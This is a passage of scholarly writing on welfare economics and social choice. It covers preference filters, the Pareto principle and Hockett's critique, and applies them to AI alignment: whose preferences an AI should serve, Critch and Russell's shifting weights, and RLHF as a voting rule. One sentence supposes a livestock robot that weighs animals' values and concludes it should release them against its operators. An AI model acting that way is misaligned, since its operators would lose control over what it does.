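Preferences based on ignorance seem easier to correct, because the correction can appeal to the person's own aims. Harsanyi proposed counting what people would want if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as they could and were in a suitable state of mind for rational choice. Suppose Ann ranks policy C above D only because she wrongly believes that C will lower her rent. If she would prefer D once she knew the truth, the only unanimous preference in the running example disappears. Most people would accept the correction in this case. But someone still has to decide which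 facts are relevant and what state of mind is suitable, and then guess what Ann would want. A smoker who knows the risks may be careless, or may value long life less than their doctor does.

Preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances are even harder to correct. A woman who was never allowed to go to school may say that she doesn't want an education. If we take her preference at face value, the injustice that shaped it becomes a reason not to educate her. Yet circumstances shape everyone's preferences, and we do not discount a farmer's love of the countryside because he grew up there. To treat the two differently, whoever builds the social welfare function needs a view about which upbringings are unjust or what makes a life go well, and must then override what the woman says.

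The choice of filter can determine which policy is chosen. Suppose 5 of Ann's 12 units under policy A come from pleasure at Ben's misfortune, and 3 of Ben's 7 units under policy B come from seeing Cal forced to follow Ben's religion.

| What counts | A | B | C | D | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 17 | 15 | 13 | 10 | A |
| Everything except malice | 12 | 15 | 13 | 10 | B |
| Everything except malice and wishes about other people's lives | 12 | 12 | 13 | 10 | C |

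In an exchange with Chang, Kaplow and Shavell allowed that a social ranking could give less to someone with objectionable preferences. But the builder's calculation here depends on how far each policy satisfies Ann's malice, not just on whether she is malicious. That is information about the source of utility, which standard welfarism excludes.

The builder also can't derive the filter from the preferences themselves. If Ann, Ben and Cal vote on the three filters and support whichever leads to the policy they like best, they will rank the filters just as they rank A, B and C. The majority cycle then returns, with each filter losing to another by two votes to one. Before holding the vote, the builder would also have to decide whether Ann may vote for the first filter out of malice. Sen's idea of letting people withdraw some of their own preferences does derive the filter from what people themselves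 want, but Ann is unlikely to withdraw her malicious preference.

Choosing not to exclude any preferences is also a value judgement, as Arrow said of the man who objects to both factory smoke and distant heathens. If the person building the social welfare function counts everything, A wins. Without Ann's pleasure at Ben's misfortune, A would lose to both B and C.

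## Whether a ranking built on Pareto can prescribe

If Ann, Ben and Cal all prefer policy C to policy D, a ranking that obeys the Pareto principle puts C higher. Economists disagree about what kind of statement "C ranks above D" is. Some hold that it only reports what people want and involves no ethics. Hockett (2007), in *The Impossibility of a Prescriptive Paretian*, argues that such a ranking cannot prescribe what anyone should do. Both claims depend on how we distinguish describing, evaluating and recommending.

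### Describing, evaluating and prescribing

"All three prefer C to D" is a description of the group, "C is better than D" is an evaluation of the policies, and "the group should choose C" is a prescription. Dutta and Pattanaik (2003) distinguish these three kinds of statement in *The Scope and Structure of Welfare Economics*, and use "prescription" only for a recommendation to choose or reject an option.

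A description implies an evaluation only if we add a value premise, which may seem too obvious to mention. Following David Hume, Dutta and Pattanaik point out that a state in which people are healthier, richer and freer is better only if health, wealth and freedom are good. For C and D, the value premise is the Pareto principle.

The step from evaluation to prescription is shorter. If C and D are the only options, it would be odd to call C better and recommend D. But an evaluation may be partial, since someone can say that D is more just than C without saying that it is better overall. Somebody also has to carry out a recommendation, and *The Non-Consequentialist Uses of Economic Analysis* notes that institutional competence matters in policy design in a way that it does not in plain evaluation. An adviser may think C the best outcome and still tell an agency to aim for B, because the agency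 would probably bungle C and end up with D.

People also judge how a group should decide, and these judgements can differ from their judgements about the options. Suppose Ann thinks A is better than C, but Ben and Cal think C is better. If Ann believes that groups should follow the majority, Dutta and Pattanaik think she can say without contradiction that A is better and that the group should choose C. One reason for her to defer, which goes back to Condorcet, is that she might be wrong. If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of identifying the better of two policies, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will identify it 64.8 per cent of the time. Dutta and Pattanaik think Ann could consistently defer even if she had no doubts, because a society needs some procedure for settling disagreements and she may value a particular procedure for its own sake.

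### The dispute between Blaug and Hennipman

In the early 1990s Mark Blaug and the Dutch economist Pieter Hennipman argued about whether calling a state Pareto optimal describes it or endorses it. *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics* (Hands, 2013) reconstructs the exchange.

Blaug held that Pareto optimality rests on three value judgements: each person is the best judge of their own welfare, social welfare depends only on the welfare of individuals, and nobody may compare one individual's welfare with another's. He thought economists had caused immense confusion by claiming that their statements about efficiency were scientific and that values entered only into debates about equity.

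Hennipman took up an argument that Chris Archibald had made in 1959. On this view, welfare economics studies how well different arrangements satisfy people's wants, just as the theory of the consumer studies how someone gets the most from a budget. The economist need not approve of the wants in either case. Any recommendation is conditional, of the form "if you want an efficient allocation, this is how to get one." Hennipman added that efficiency is not always desirable, since one might well prefer an inefficient Gestapo to an efficient one.

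Hands finds that Hennipman and Blaug were often talking at cross-purposes. Hennipman used "normative" to mean ethical, as most economists do, whereas Blaug sometimes included rules of scientific method. Hands thinks the ban on comparing people's welfare is a rule of method, because it concerns what economists can measure. The two also disagreed about what welfare economics is. Hennipman thought it could stop at labelling allocations efficient or inefficient, while Blaug saw it as a way of evaluating policies. Hands adds an argument in Blaug's favour, that even consumer theory contains norms. Economists assume that people's preferences are transitive because they think a rational person's would be, not because they have discovered that they are.

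Much of the disagreement between Hennipman and Blaug disappears once we separate describing from evaluating. Hennipman is right that "all three people prefer C to D" is a neutral statement, since anyone can check it without caring what happens to them. But "C is better than D" needs an ethical premise, as Blaug says, and most people who hear that a policy is inefficient will take it as a criticism. An economist who studies markets can therefore use Hennipman's neutral reading, but someone building a social ranking can't, because the ranking is an evaluation.

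### Hockett's argument

Blaug thought Paretian economics contains more ethics than its users admit, but Hockett, a law professor at Cornell, thinks it leaves no room for ethics at all. He starts by distinguishing preferences from principles. Preferences, as he uses the word, are for goods, services and the like. Principles are about which preferences to encourage, and whose to satisfy when they conflict. Ann's wish for A is a preference, while the view that her wish should count no more than Ben's is a principle.

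Two definitions follow.

- A social welfare function is prescriptive if it can give complete and precise expression to the principles by which an analyst judges states better or worse. Otherwise it is merely descriptive.
- A function is incumbent in a state if an analyst in that state actually uses it, or the principles behind it, to judge which states are better.

A social state is a complete description, so it includes whether an analyst is using a particular function. Hockett then asks the reader to accept two axioms.

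- Axiom 1: other things being equal, a prescriptive function ranks a state higher if the function is incumbent there.
- Axiom 2: for any prescriptive function that takes account of preferences, and for any state, there is a purely welfarist function that matches it in that state as far as preferences are concerned.

He defends Axiom 1 by arguing that nobody engages in ethical inquiry without thinking it good to do so. If ethical inquiry is good, the world is better for containing it, and a function that expresses all the analyst's values has to reflect this. He thinks ordinary preferences are different, because a person can want something without thinking it good that they want it. Axiom 2 looks like a formality. For example, if a prescriptive function adds up utilities and then adds 1 for its own use, the matching welfarist function is the sum of utilities alone.

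Proposition 1 states that no prescriptive social welfare function is welfarist. The proof is short.

1. Take a state x in which an analyst uses a prescriptive function W.
2. By Axiom 2, take another state x′ which matches x as far as preferences are concerned, but in which nobody uses W.
3. By Axiom 1, W ranks x above x′.
4. Everyone has the same utility in x and x′, so a welfarist function would rank them equally. W is therefore not welfarist.

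For example, if Ann, Ben and Cal have utilities of 12, 1 and 4 in both states, W might give x a score of 18 and x′ a score of 17.

Proposition 2 extends the result to all three versions of the Pareto principle. With a single profile and a transitive ranking, Pareto indifference leads directly to welfarism. For weak Pareto, Hockett adapts Kaplow and Shavell's proof that a continuous rule satisfying it must be welfarist. The same proof covers strong Pareto, which implies weak Pareto. Each version therefore leads to welfarism, which Proposition 1 excludes. Hockett concludes that economists who want to prescribe should abandon Pareto entirely.

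### Whether the proof works

The objections in this part are an assessment of the proof, not a summary of published replies to it.

The first problem is in step 2, which needs a second state, x′, in which nobody uses W and everyone is exactly as well off as in x. Axiom 2 provides only a second function for scoring x, which does not show that such a state exists. In step 4, Hockett infers that each person has the same utility in both states from the fact that the preference parts of the two functions give the same score. This does not follow, because different utilities can produce the same score. For example, utilities of 12, 1 and 4 have the same sum as utilities of 8, 5 and 4. *Pareto versus Welfare* (Hockett 2008), a reworked version of the article, keeps both steps.

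He could repair the proof by assuming that there are two states which differ only in whether an analyst uses W, and that everyone is indifferent between them. This assumption is stronger than it seems, because the analyst's own utility counts too. Suppose Ann is the analyst and gains 1 unit of utility from ethical inquiry. The utilities are then 13, 1 and 4 when she uses W and 12, 1 and 4 when she does not. The plain sum ranks the first state higher because of Ann's extra unit, so a welfarist function can satisfy Axiom 1 after all.

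Hockett would answer that Ann's commitment to inquiry is a principle, not a preference, so it does not belong in her utility. But his formal model gives each person a function that ranks complete states of the world, and it does not limit people to caring about goods and services. If he imposed that limit, the result would apply only to welfarists who ignore people's moral concerns. Kaplow and Shavell, his main targets, count those concerns when people have them.

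Suppose, though, that even Ann is indifferent between some pair of states. A welfarist still need not accept Axiom 1, because people can value an inquiry as a means. Someone who checks a train timetable thinks it worth doing because it helps her catch the train. If she would have caught the same train anyway, she need not think that checking made the world better. Similarly, an analyst who wants people to be well off has a good reason to find out which policies would achieve that. But Axiom 1 concerns two states in which the inquiry made no difference to anyone, so her reason doesn't apply there. Her decision to do the work shows that she thought it worthwhile, but not that she valued it apart from its effects.

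In 2008 Hockett replied to a related objection, which draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea of a self-effacing theory, a moral theory which implies that things would go better if people did not believe it. A utilitarian might conclude, for instance, that parents who constantly calculate total welfare bring up unhappy children. Hockett answers that a theorist is part of the world she evaluates, so a statement of her values is incomplete if it omits her own activity. This is true if she values the activity for itself, but if she values it only for its effects on people, a function that counts what happens to people already includes those effects.

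Axiom 1 therefore assumes a value beyond welfare, because it can rank one state above another even when each person has the same utility in both. If such a pair of states exists, the axiom contradicts welfarism on its own, whereas Arrow's conditions conflict only when all of them are combined. A welfarist would reject the axiom from the start, so the proof gives them no reason to change their mind.

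Someone who accepts Axiom 1 can still keep weak and strong Pareto. Suppose utilities are whole numbers, and W adds them up, plus half a point if an analyst is using it. If one state is better for someone and worse for nobody, its sum is at least 1 higher, so the half point cannot reverse the ranking. W satisfies Axiom 1 and both of these Pareto principles, and violates only Pareto indifference. When utilities can take any value, the analyst can use incumbency only as a tiebreaker, with the same result. Proposition 2 does not cover such rules, because Hockett's definition of a strictly Paretian function includes continuity. He acknowledges in a footnote that the proof does not cover Chang's discontinuous rules, but still recommends giving up Pareto.

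The extra value also almost never changes what the analyst recommends. If Ann uses W to choose between A, B, C and D, she is using it whichever policy she picks. Adding a point to each policy for this changes the totals from 17, 15, 13 and 10 to 18, 16, 14 and 11, and A still comes first. Only an unusual option, such as abolishing her own research institute, could make the extra point affect her choice. A welfarist function that omits it will therefore usually prescribe the same policies, in Dutta and Pattanaik's sense of recommending a choice.

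The 2008 article says more openly that such a function might lack completeness. It replaces "prescriptive" with "normatively complete", and allows that governments may use Paretian functions to instruct their officials. Hockett writes that the Pareto principle becomes an unobjectionable test of efficiency if we have reason to think that the benefits will end up fairly divided. This conclusion is much weaker than the title of the 2007 article suggests.

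### Redundant or forbidding

Hockett also makes an informal argument that does not depend on the axioms. If everyone simply says yes to a change, there is nothing to judge, and the Pareto principle only confirms their agreement. But if everyone gains and some gain more than others, the gains could be shared out differently, and people may have competing claims to them, especially if they are a windfall that nobody earned. As Hockett reads it, the principle then requires us to leave the gains wherever they happen to fall. It would forbid the judgement that is needed, about how to share the gains, and would measure gains and losses from a status quo with no ethical standing.

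Suppose Ann and Ben each have a utility of 5, and a windfall could raise them to 9 and 6 or to 7 and 7. The Pareto principle ranks both results above the present state but does not rank them against each other, and this does not forbid a move from one to the other. To choose between them, someone constructing a social welfare function can add leximin, which favours the equal result here, or the utilitarian sum, which favours the unequal one. Both are compatible with strong Pareto.

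Hockett's complaint is fair against anyone who uses the Pareto principle as their only standard, or who treats any change that makes someone worse off as forbidden. Few economists would explicitly defend either position. In an encyclopedia entry quoted in *Equity and the Pareto Principle*, Sean Ingham writes that economists typically find it indisputable that good policies must be Pareto optimal, but that few would claim this is enough to make a policy good.

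The principle is still useful when everyone agrees. Groups sometimes choose an option that all their members like less than another one, as Ann, Ben and Cal would if a series of majority votes took them from C to D. Even when people agree on the best option, they may not act on it. Suppose two fishermen share a lake, with these utilities.

| | Ben fishes lightly | Ben fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
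| **Ann fishes lightly** | Ann 3, Ben 3 | Ann 1, Ben 4 |
| **Ann fishes heavily** | Ann 4, Ben 1 | Ann 2, Ben 2 |

Each of the two fishers does better by fishing heavily, whatever the other does, so they end up with 2 each, although each would get 3 if both fished lightly. The judgement that light fishing by both would be better gives them a reason to agree on a limit and enforce it.

People can also reasonably refuse to follow a unanimous preference, for example when it rests on conflicting beliefs, which they couldn't do if the Pareto principle had no content. Hockett's own formal argument depends on the principle having content. He objects that under weak Pareto, a sliver of ice cream for everyone would outweigh any other value, however important. If so, the principle can decide between two states even when everyone agrees about them.

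### What preferences cannot supply

The 2008 article contains a better argument, which holds even though the proof fails. Before anyone can combine preferences, somebody has to decide whose preferences to include and how much weight to give each person. Hockett argues that we cannot settle this by consulting preferences.

The group could try to choose the weights by vote. Suppose it will adopt the policy with the highest weighted sum of utilities, and there are two proposals for the weights. One halves Ann's weight, which leads to B. The other quadruples Cal's weight, which leads to C. Ann and Ben prefer B to C, so they vote for the first proposal. Cal votes for the second, and the result depends on how the group counts the votes.

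| Weights used to count the votes | Votes for halving Ann's weight | Votes for multiplying Cal's by four | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2 | 1 | Halving Ann's |
| Ann's weight halved | 1.5 | 1 | Halving Ann's |
| Cal's weight multiplied by four | 2 | 4 | Multiplying Cal's |

Each proposal wins if we count the votes by its own weights. The group could vote again on how to count this vote, but it would then have to decide how to count that one, and so on without end. Most people would stop the regress by giving everyone one vote at the start. Hockett agrees that this is attractive, but points out that it attracts us because we already think it fair, and that standard of fairness did not come from the preferences of Ann, Ben and Cal.

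Hockett also concludes, more ambitiously, that fairness is part of what social welfare means, since judgements of fairness determine the weights. He thinks the phrase "fairness versus welfare" confuses a pattern of distribution with the thing distributed. He also wants the function to include an explicit term for the standards behind it, because analysts may otherwise forget that they relied on any. But the reason for a formula need not be a term in it. A teacher who counts an exam for 60 per cent of the final mark and coursework for 40 per cent should be able to defend those weights, but the defence is not a third component of the mark. Likewise, someone building a social welfare function can choose equal weights because they are fair and then rank states by people's utilities alone. Publishing the reasons alongside the formula would address Hockett's worry that analysts may forget them.

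Unanimity does not avoid the regress. If Ann, Ben and Cal all accepted equal weights, there would be no need to count votes, but their agreement would settle the question only if nobody else had standing, and someone would have to decide that before asking them. Hockett observes that most welfare theorists leave out the preferences of animals, and he suspects that the lack of any request from animals is only part of the reason.

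## Whose preferences an AI system should serve

An AI system that serves many people has to rank some responses or actions above others, and those people will often disagree about the order. Its developer therefore has to build something like a social ranking. A policy analyst can usually rely on the law or an employer, such as a government that answers to its own residents, to determine whose preferences count. The developer of a system sold in many countries has no such guidance.

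### The developer's decisions

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the developer's choices into three groups.

- Standing: whose values the system takes into account.
- Measurement: how the system finds out what they value.
- Aggregation: how it combines their values into one view to act on.

His main example is a self-driving car, which can go faster, which suits its passengers, or slower, which saves energy and suits nearly everyone else. One study he cites found that energy efficiency varied by 13 per cent depending on how the car was programmed. If the car learns its driving style from its passengers, they have standing and other people do not, even if the developer never thought of it that way. The car's behaviour also depends on how preferences are measured. If a passenger is an environmentalist who drives fast, a car that copies her driving will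 speed, but one that asks her how people ought to drive will slow down.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) raises similar questions about chatbots. Companies train chatbots partly by showing people several responses and asking which is best. They then fit a reward model, a scoring function that predicts these choices, and use it to train the chatbot. Someone has to decide which people to ask, what criteria to give them and how to combine their judgements. It is also unclear how these judgements relate to what people prefer. An annotator asked to pick the more "helpful" of two responses may pick one she would rather nobody received.

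Some developers instead write down principles and have an AI model judge responses against them, a method called constitutional AI. The question is then who writes them. Conitzer and colleagues quote the researchers who introduced the method as saying that they chose their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes.

Baum argues that an AI system would need a list of people to consult before it could work out who should count. Women in the United States, for example, got the vote when men voted to give it to them. A developer ends this regress, which Hockett described for weights, by choosing the first list.

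Baum concludes that the case for having AI follow society's values is weak. Many developers favor this approach to avoid imposing their own values, but they still have to make ethical choices. Baum is right that these choices are unavoidable, but that does not by itself make the case weak. People who draft a democratic constitution also decide who may vote, and we still distinguish that from writing all the laws themselves.

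### Unanimity depends on who is counted

Suppose an AI system plans deliveries. Ben runs the firm that pays for the system, Cal is the customer who gives it instructions, and Ann lives on the route. Policies A to D are four delivery plans, with the same utilities as before. Ben and Cal both prefer C to A, so if the system counts only their preferences, the Pareto principle excludes A. But A has the highest total utility when Ann is counted too.

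| Left out | What everyone else agrees on | Pareto optimal plans | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | C over D | A, B, C | A (17) |
| Ann | C over D, C over A, D over A | B, C | C (10) |
| Ben | A over B, C over D | A, C | A (16) |
| Cal | B over C, B over D, C over D | A, B | A and B (13 each) |

If any one of the three people is left out, the other two both reject that person's favourite plan. A developer who can choose the group can therefore use the Pareto principle to exclude any of the three leading plans, even though the principle looks like a very modest requirement once the group is fixed. Counting more people has the opposite effect. If a fourth person preferred D to C, there would be no pair of plans on which everyone agreed.

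In the extreme case, only one person's preferences count, and the Pareto principle settles every choice. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, notes that much alignment research fits a system to one individual's values, which amounts to giving standing only to that person.

The same article lists ways to exploit the choice of group. A developer might give standing only to allies. An outsider could change who is in the group, in Baum's extreme case by killing everyone with rival values. A system that follows the values of everyone currently alive would then adopt the killer's. Fixing the group's membership at the start would remove this incentive, but it would also exclude everyone born later.

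### Candidates for standing

A user has a strong claim to have her preferences served when her request affects nobody else. Someone who asks for help with her diary knows better than a stranger what she wants to write. The claim is weaker when the request leaves other people worse off, as with the fast car. Serving each user separately also has a drawback for the user. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods now exist for learning a person's preferences from a few choices, and that these methods may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

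Operators, the businesses that pay to build products on a model, can claim a say because they know what the product is for and are responsible for it. A bank may reasonably want its assistant to discuss only banking. But while paying for a system shows that a business has money and a use for it, it doesn't show that the business's preferences matter more than other people's. An operator's interests can also conflict with the user's, for instance if the bank's most profitable loan is a bad one for the customer.

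The annotators who compare responses rarely have much at stake. They are useful because a developer can hire them quickly, train them and check their work. Halpern and colleagues explain that standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one correct answer. That is reasonable when they are judging whether a summary leaves out a fact. But when they disagree about how to discuss religion, the method lets the views of whoever was hired stand in for everyone else's.

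A developer could choose annotators the way some governments choose members of citizens' assemblies, by drawing a sample that resembles the population. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest letting the people affected elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. They raise the possibility of giving experienced annotators more weight, which would violate anonymity. It makes sense to give doctors more weight on whether two drugs interact, but less sense to do so on whether a patient should value a longer life over a more comfortable one.

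Third parties, like Ann on the delivery route, have a claim because the system can harm them without their consent. Conitzer and colleagues define stakeholders as the people a system will affect, and think that ideally all of their preferences would be considered. But it is hard to decide which effects should count. Lewd's reading affected Prude, for example, and a developer who counts every such effect will need one of the preference filters discussed earlier.

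One could therefore consult the wider public, at least about general rules. Conitzer and colleagues expect broad consultation to produce fairer systems, more accurate answers on questions of fact, and wider acceptance. But someone would have to decide which country's public to consult and whether to include people who want to do harm. Baum points out that excluding them requires a definition of who they are, and that ideas about madness have changed greatly. Children are another hard case. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and their parents may represent their interests better than their opinions.

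The people who choose to interact with an AI system don't necessarily represent the public. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they soon taught it to produce obscenities.

Future people have a claim because decisions made now may affect them greatly and because there may be a vast number of them. Earth could remain habitable for a few billion years. Counting present people's concern for their descendants is not a reliable substitute for counting future people themselves, because measurements of that concern vary so widely. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future that found annual discount rates from −6 per cent, which makes later benefits worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes later benefits worth nothing.

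The case against giving future people standing is that nobody can ask them what they prefer, so a representative would have to speak for them. If each future person had an equal vote, that representative would outvote everyone alive, and the developer would in effect have let the representative decide.

Animals raise a similar problem, since they exist and can suffer but cannot state their preferences. Baum considers robots that manage livestock. A robot that learns only from farm managers may treat animals worse than human farmhands did, because it lacks the farmhands' empathy. A robot that counts the animals' values might treat them much better or, in an extreme case, conclude that it should release them. Its designers would have to interpret cows' behaviour or brain scans without knowing what it is like to be a cow. Counting animals' interests, such as freedom from pain, may be easier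 than guessing their preferences, but it goes beyond combining preferences.

Baum adds AI systems to the list of those whose preferences might count. If they had votes, anyone who could copy a system could multiply its votes, but he thinks excluding them merely because they might win would arguably be unjust.

### Who is counted in practice

Companies have mostly recruited annotators where they could hire them easily, and Conitzer and colleagues give Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge as examples. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mainly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that pairs of these annotators agreed about 73 per cent of the time, and acknowledged that the group did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it. Even a random sample of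 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on a question that divided the public evenly.

In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys to nine language models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The gap between models and groups was typically about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and well-off people, while people over 65 were among the groups whose views the models reflected worst. The results suggest that feedback can move a model towards some groups' views and away from others', but the models are now several generations old, so the figures do not describe today's assistants.

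For the PRISM dataset, published in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited a larger and more varied pool of 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated 21 models in 8,011 conversations. The ranking of the models depended on whose ratings went into it. But a better sample solves only part of the problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise not only from the annotators to the wider population, but also to new prompts and to responses that nobody has rated.

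Developers also publish documents that specify whom a model should serve. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, sets out a chain of command in which the company's rules come first, then the instructions of the business that builds the product, then the user's. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 names three "principals" on whose behalf the model acts: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators may limit what the model does for users but may not turn it against them. Under the constitution, the model should also consider other people's interests but need not follow their instructions.

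In the delivery example, Ben and Cal would be principals and Ann would not. Both prefer C to A, so the system would choose C over A unless the harm to Ann was serious enough to rule it out. This gives Ann some protection without giving her a vote. The arrangement is workable, since a system cannot take instructions from everyone it might affect, but the developer must decide how much harm is too much.

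The companies have occasionally asked the public about such rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. A research model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on the company's, and did about equally well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle on disability to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

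In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec. They largely agreed with the document, and the company revised some passages where they did not. A thousand well-chosen people can represent a country's opinion quite accurately, which is a great improvement on 40 contractors. But in both exercises the company chose the questions and decided which answers to act on, so the participants could influence the outcome but not control it.

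### Principals with different beliefs

Even when only two people's preferences count, serving both is complicated if they expect different things to happen. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives a condition that any Pareto optimal system must satisfy in this case. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates it with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

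If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so before they see the cake, they both prefer the second policy.

A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, splitting the cake scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). Splitting is best when r is between one third and two thirds, Alice gets everything when r is higher, and Bob gets everything when it is lower. The colour does not affect these scores, so it can matter only when two options tie, at exactly one third or two thirds. The robot could then break the tie by colour, but no way of breaking it gives both people an expected 27.

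The weights therefore have to change. Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, at every step, the system chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here P₁ is the probability that the first person's original beliefs assigned to everything the system has observed so far, given the system's actions. E₁ is the first person's expected utility from the action, according to that person's beliefs after the same observations. P₂ and E₂ are the corresponding quantities for the second person.

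The proof has three steps.

1. The system can choose at random between policies, so the pairs of expected utilities that it can achieve form a convex set, one without dents. Any Pareto optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own beliefs.
2. This weighted sum is also the expected utility of one imaginary person who is unsure which of two worlds she is in. With probability w₁ the world works as Alice believes and Alice's utilities are the ones that matter. With probability w₂ it works as Bob believes and Bob's utilities matter.
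3. The imaginary person learns from evidence in the usual way, by Bayes' rule. When something happens that Alice thought more likely than Bob did, Alice's world becomes more probable, and its probability is Alice's weight.

Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is now above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. Milder disagreements shift the weights more slowly. If Alice had given red a probability of 0.6 and Bob 0.4, her weight would rise only to 0.6 and the robot would still split the cake. If she did equally well on a second prediction, her weight would reach 0.69 and she would get all of the next cake. When people share the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

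In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple system of this kind and observed it settling such bets. They also have larger cases in mind, including two nations sharing one very powerful AI system. Critch and Russell hope that making joint ownership more attractive would discourage nations from racing to build rival systems.

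### Whether the loser would accept the result

The policy is Pareto optimal only ex ante, as Alice and Bob see it before the robot acts. Splitting the cake produces a total utility of 40 whatever the cake's colour, while the bet produces 30, so they could not both prefer the bet if they had the same beliefs. Like Ann and Ben's earlier bet, this one depends on spurious agreement in Mongin's sense and fails the test Gilboa and colleagues proposed. Someone who gives no weight to spurious agreement has no reason to want a robot that shifts its priorities like this.

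Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, when he could have had half. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement helps only if the principals are still willing to uphold it after the bets are settled, and that in real life the principals are usually still around to interfere. Bob has some reason to keep his word, as people do when they pay gambling debts, because he knew the rule and would have taken the whole cake if it had been green.

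But this debt may have no limit. The new weights apply to everything the system does afterwards, including matters unconnected with the original disagreement. If a country misjudged one early event, the shared system could give its rival nine times as much weight from then on. If the country had considered the event impossible and it happened anyway, its own weight would fall to zero permanently. Luck can also shift the weights, because if red and green cakes are in fact equally common, Alice's prediction was no better than Bob's.

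Such a country would have a strong motive to disable the system or leave the agreement. The two sides could set a minimum weight for each in advance. Each would then expect to do a little worse by its own beliefs, but the loser would have a reason to stay. They could also share what they know before setting the weights. The theorem assumes that they have already done so and still disagree, each knowing what the other believes. Critch and Russell leave the question of how to help people reach that point to future work.

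### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the target of alignment, because a ranking of options omits the reasons behind it and people may have no settled ranking when their values are hard to compare. They propose that an AI system instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards.

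Evidence about measuring preferences supports part of this objection. The environmentalist who drives fast has given two answers, and neither is obviously her real preference. Conitzer and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to choose how to allocate kidneys became indecisive because of the moral stakes. Some people also hold values they refuse to trade off against others. Baum imagines one person who thinks heavy pollution must never be allowed and another who thinks nobody may ever be told how to drive. If the system records both views as infinitely strong, it cannot add them up, and if it records them as finite, it misrepresents both people.

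A defender of preferences can reply that the word can cover more than what an annotator clicks on. Arrow let people rank social states on any grounds, including their moral principles, and they could also rank standards of conduct. Negotiating those standards involves preferences too. If Ann, Ben and Cal want different standards for an assistant, they need a way to choose one, and that choice raises all the earlier problems of standing and aggregation.

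The reply is correct, but the proposal is still useful because people may agree about a role even when they disagree about the cases that fall under it. Ann and Ben may each wish that the other's favourite political book did not exist, yet both may want a librarian who will find either. They would disagree if asked to compare the librarian's individual acts, but they might agree if asked what librarians are for. The reply therefore counts most against inferring values from choices between single responses.

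Some disagreements do not need a common answer. Conitzer and colleagues compare them to friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. Different communities could likewise have different AI systems. This would not work for a government that needs one system for all its citizens, and separate systems with opposed goals might come into conflict. It also would not help Ann, because a delivery plan made by someone else's system would still send the vans down her street.

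## What preference training does with disagreement

Suppose A, B, C and D are four chatbot responses to the same request, and Ann, Ben and Cal are annotators who rank them as they ranked the policies. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns their conflicting rankings into one set of scores, so it works as a voting rule even if the developer never chose one.

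### How the training works

Once people have compared the responses in pairs, RLHF has two more steps.

1. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y). The usual formula, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, predicts that a person will pick y over z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent.
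2. The developer trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the chatbot's new probability of producing y is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(s × r(y)). The number s is larger when the penalty is weaker.

The Bradley-Terry formula has one score per response for everybody, so it treats any disagreement between Ann and Ben as noise.

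### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Let p(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and suppose that people compare every pair equally often. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that minimise the loss

L(r) = −Σ p(y ≻ z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different responses. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the best scores rank the responses by Borda count. It assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

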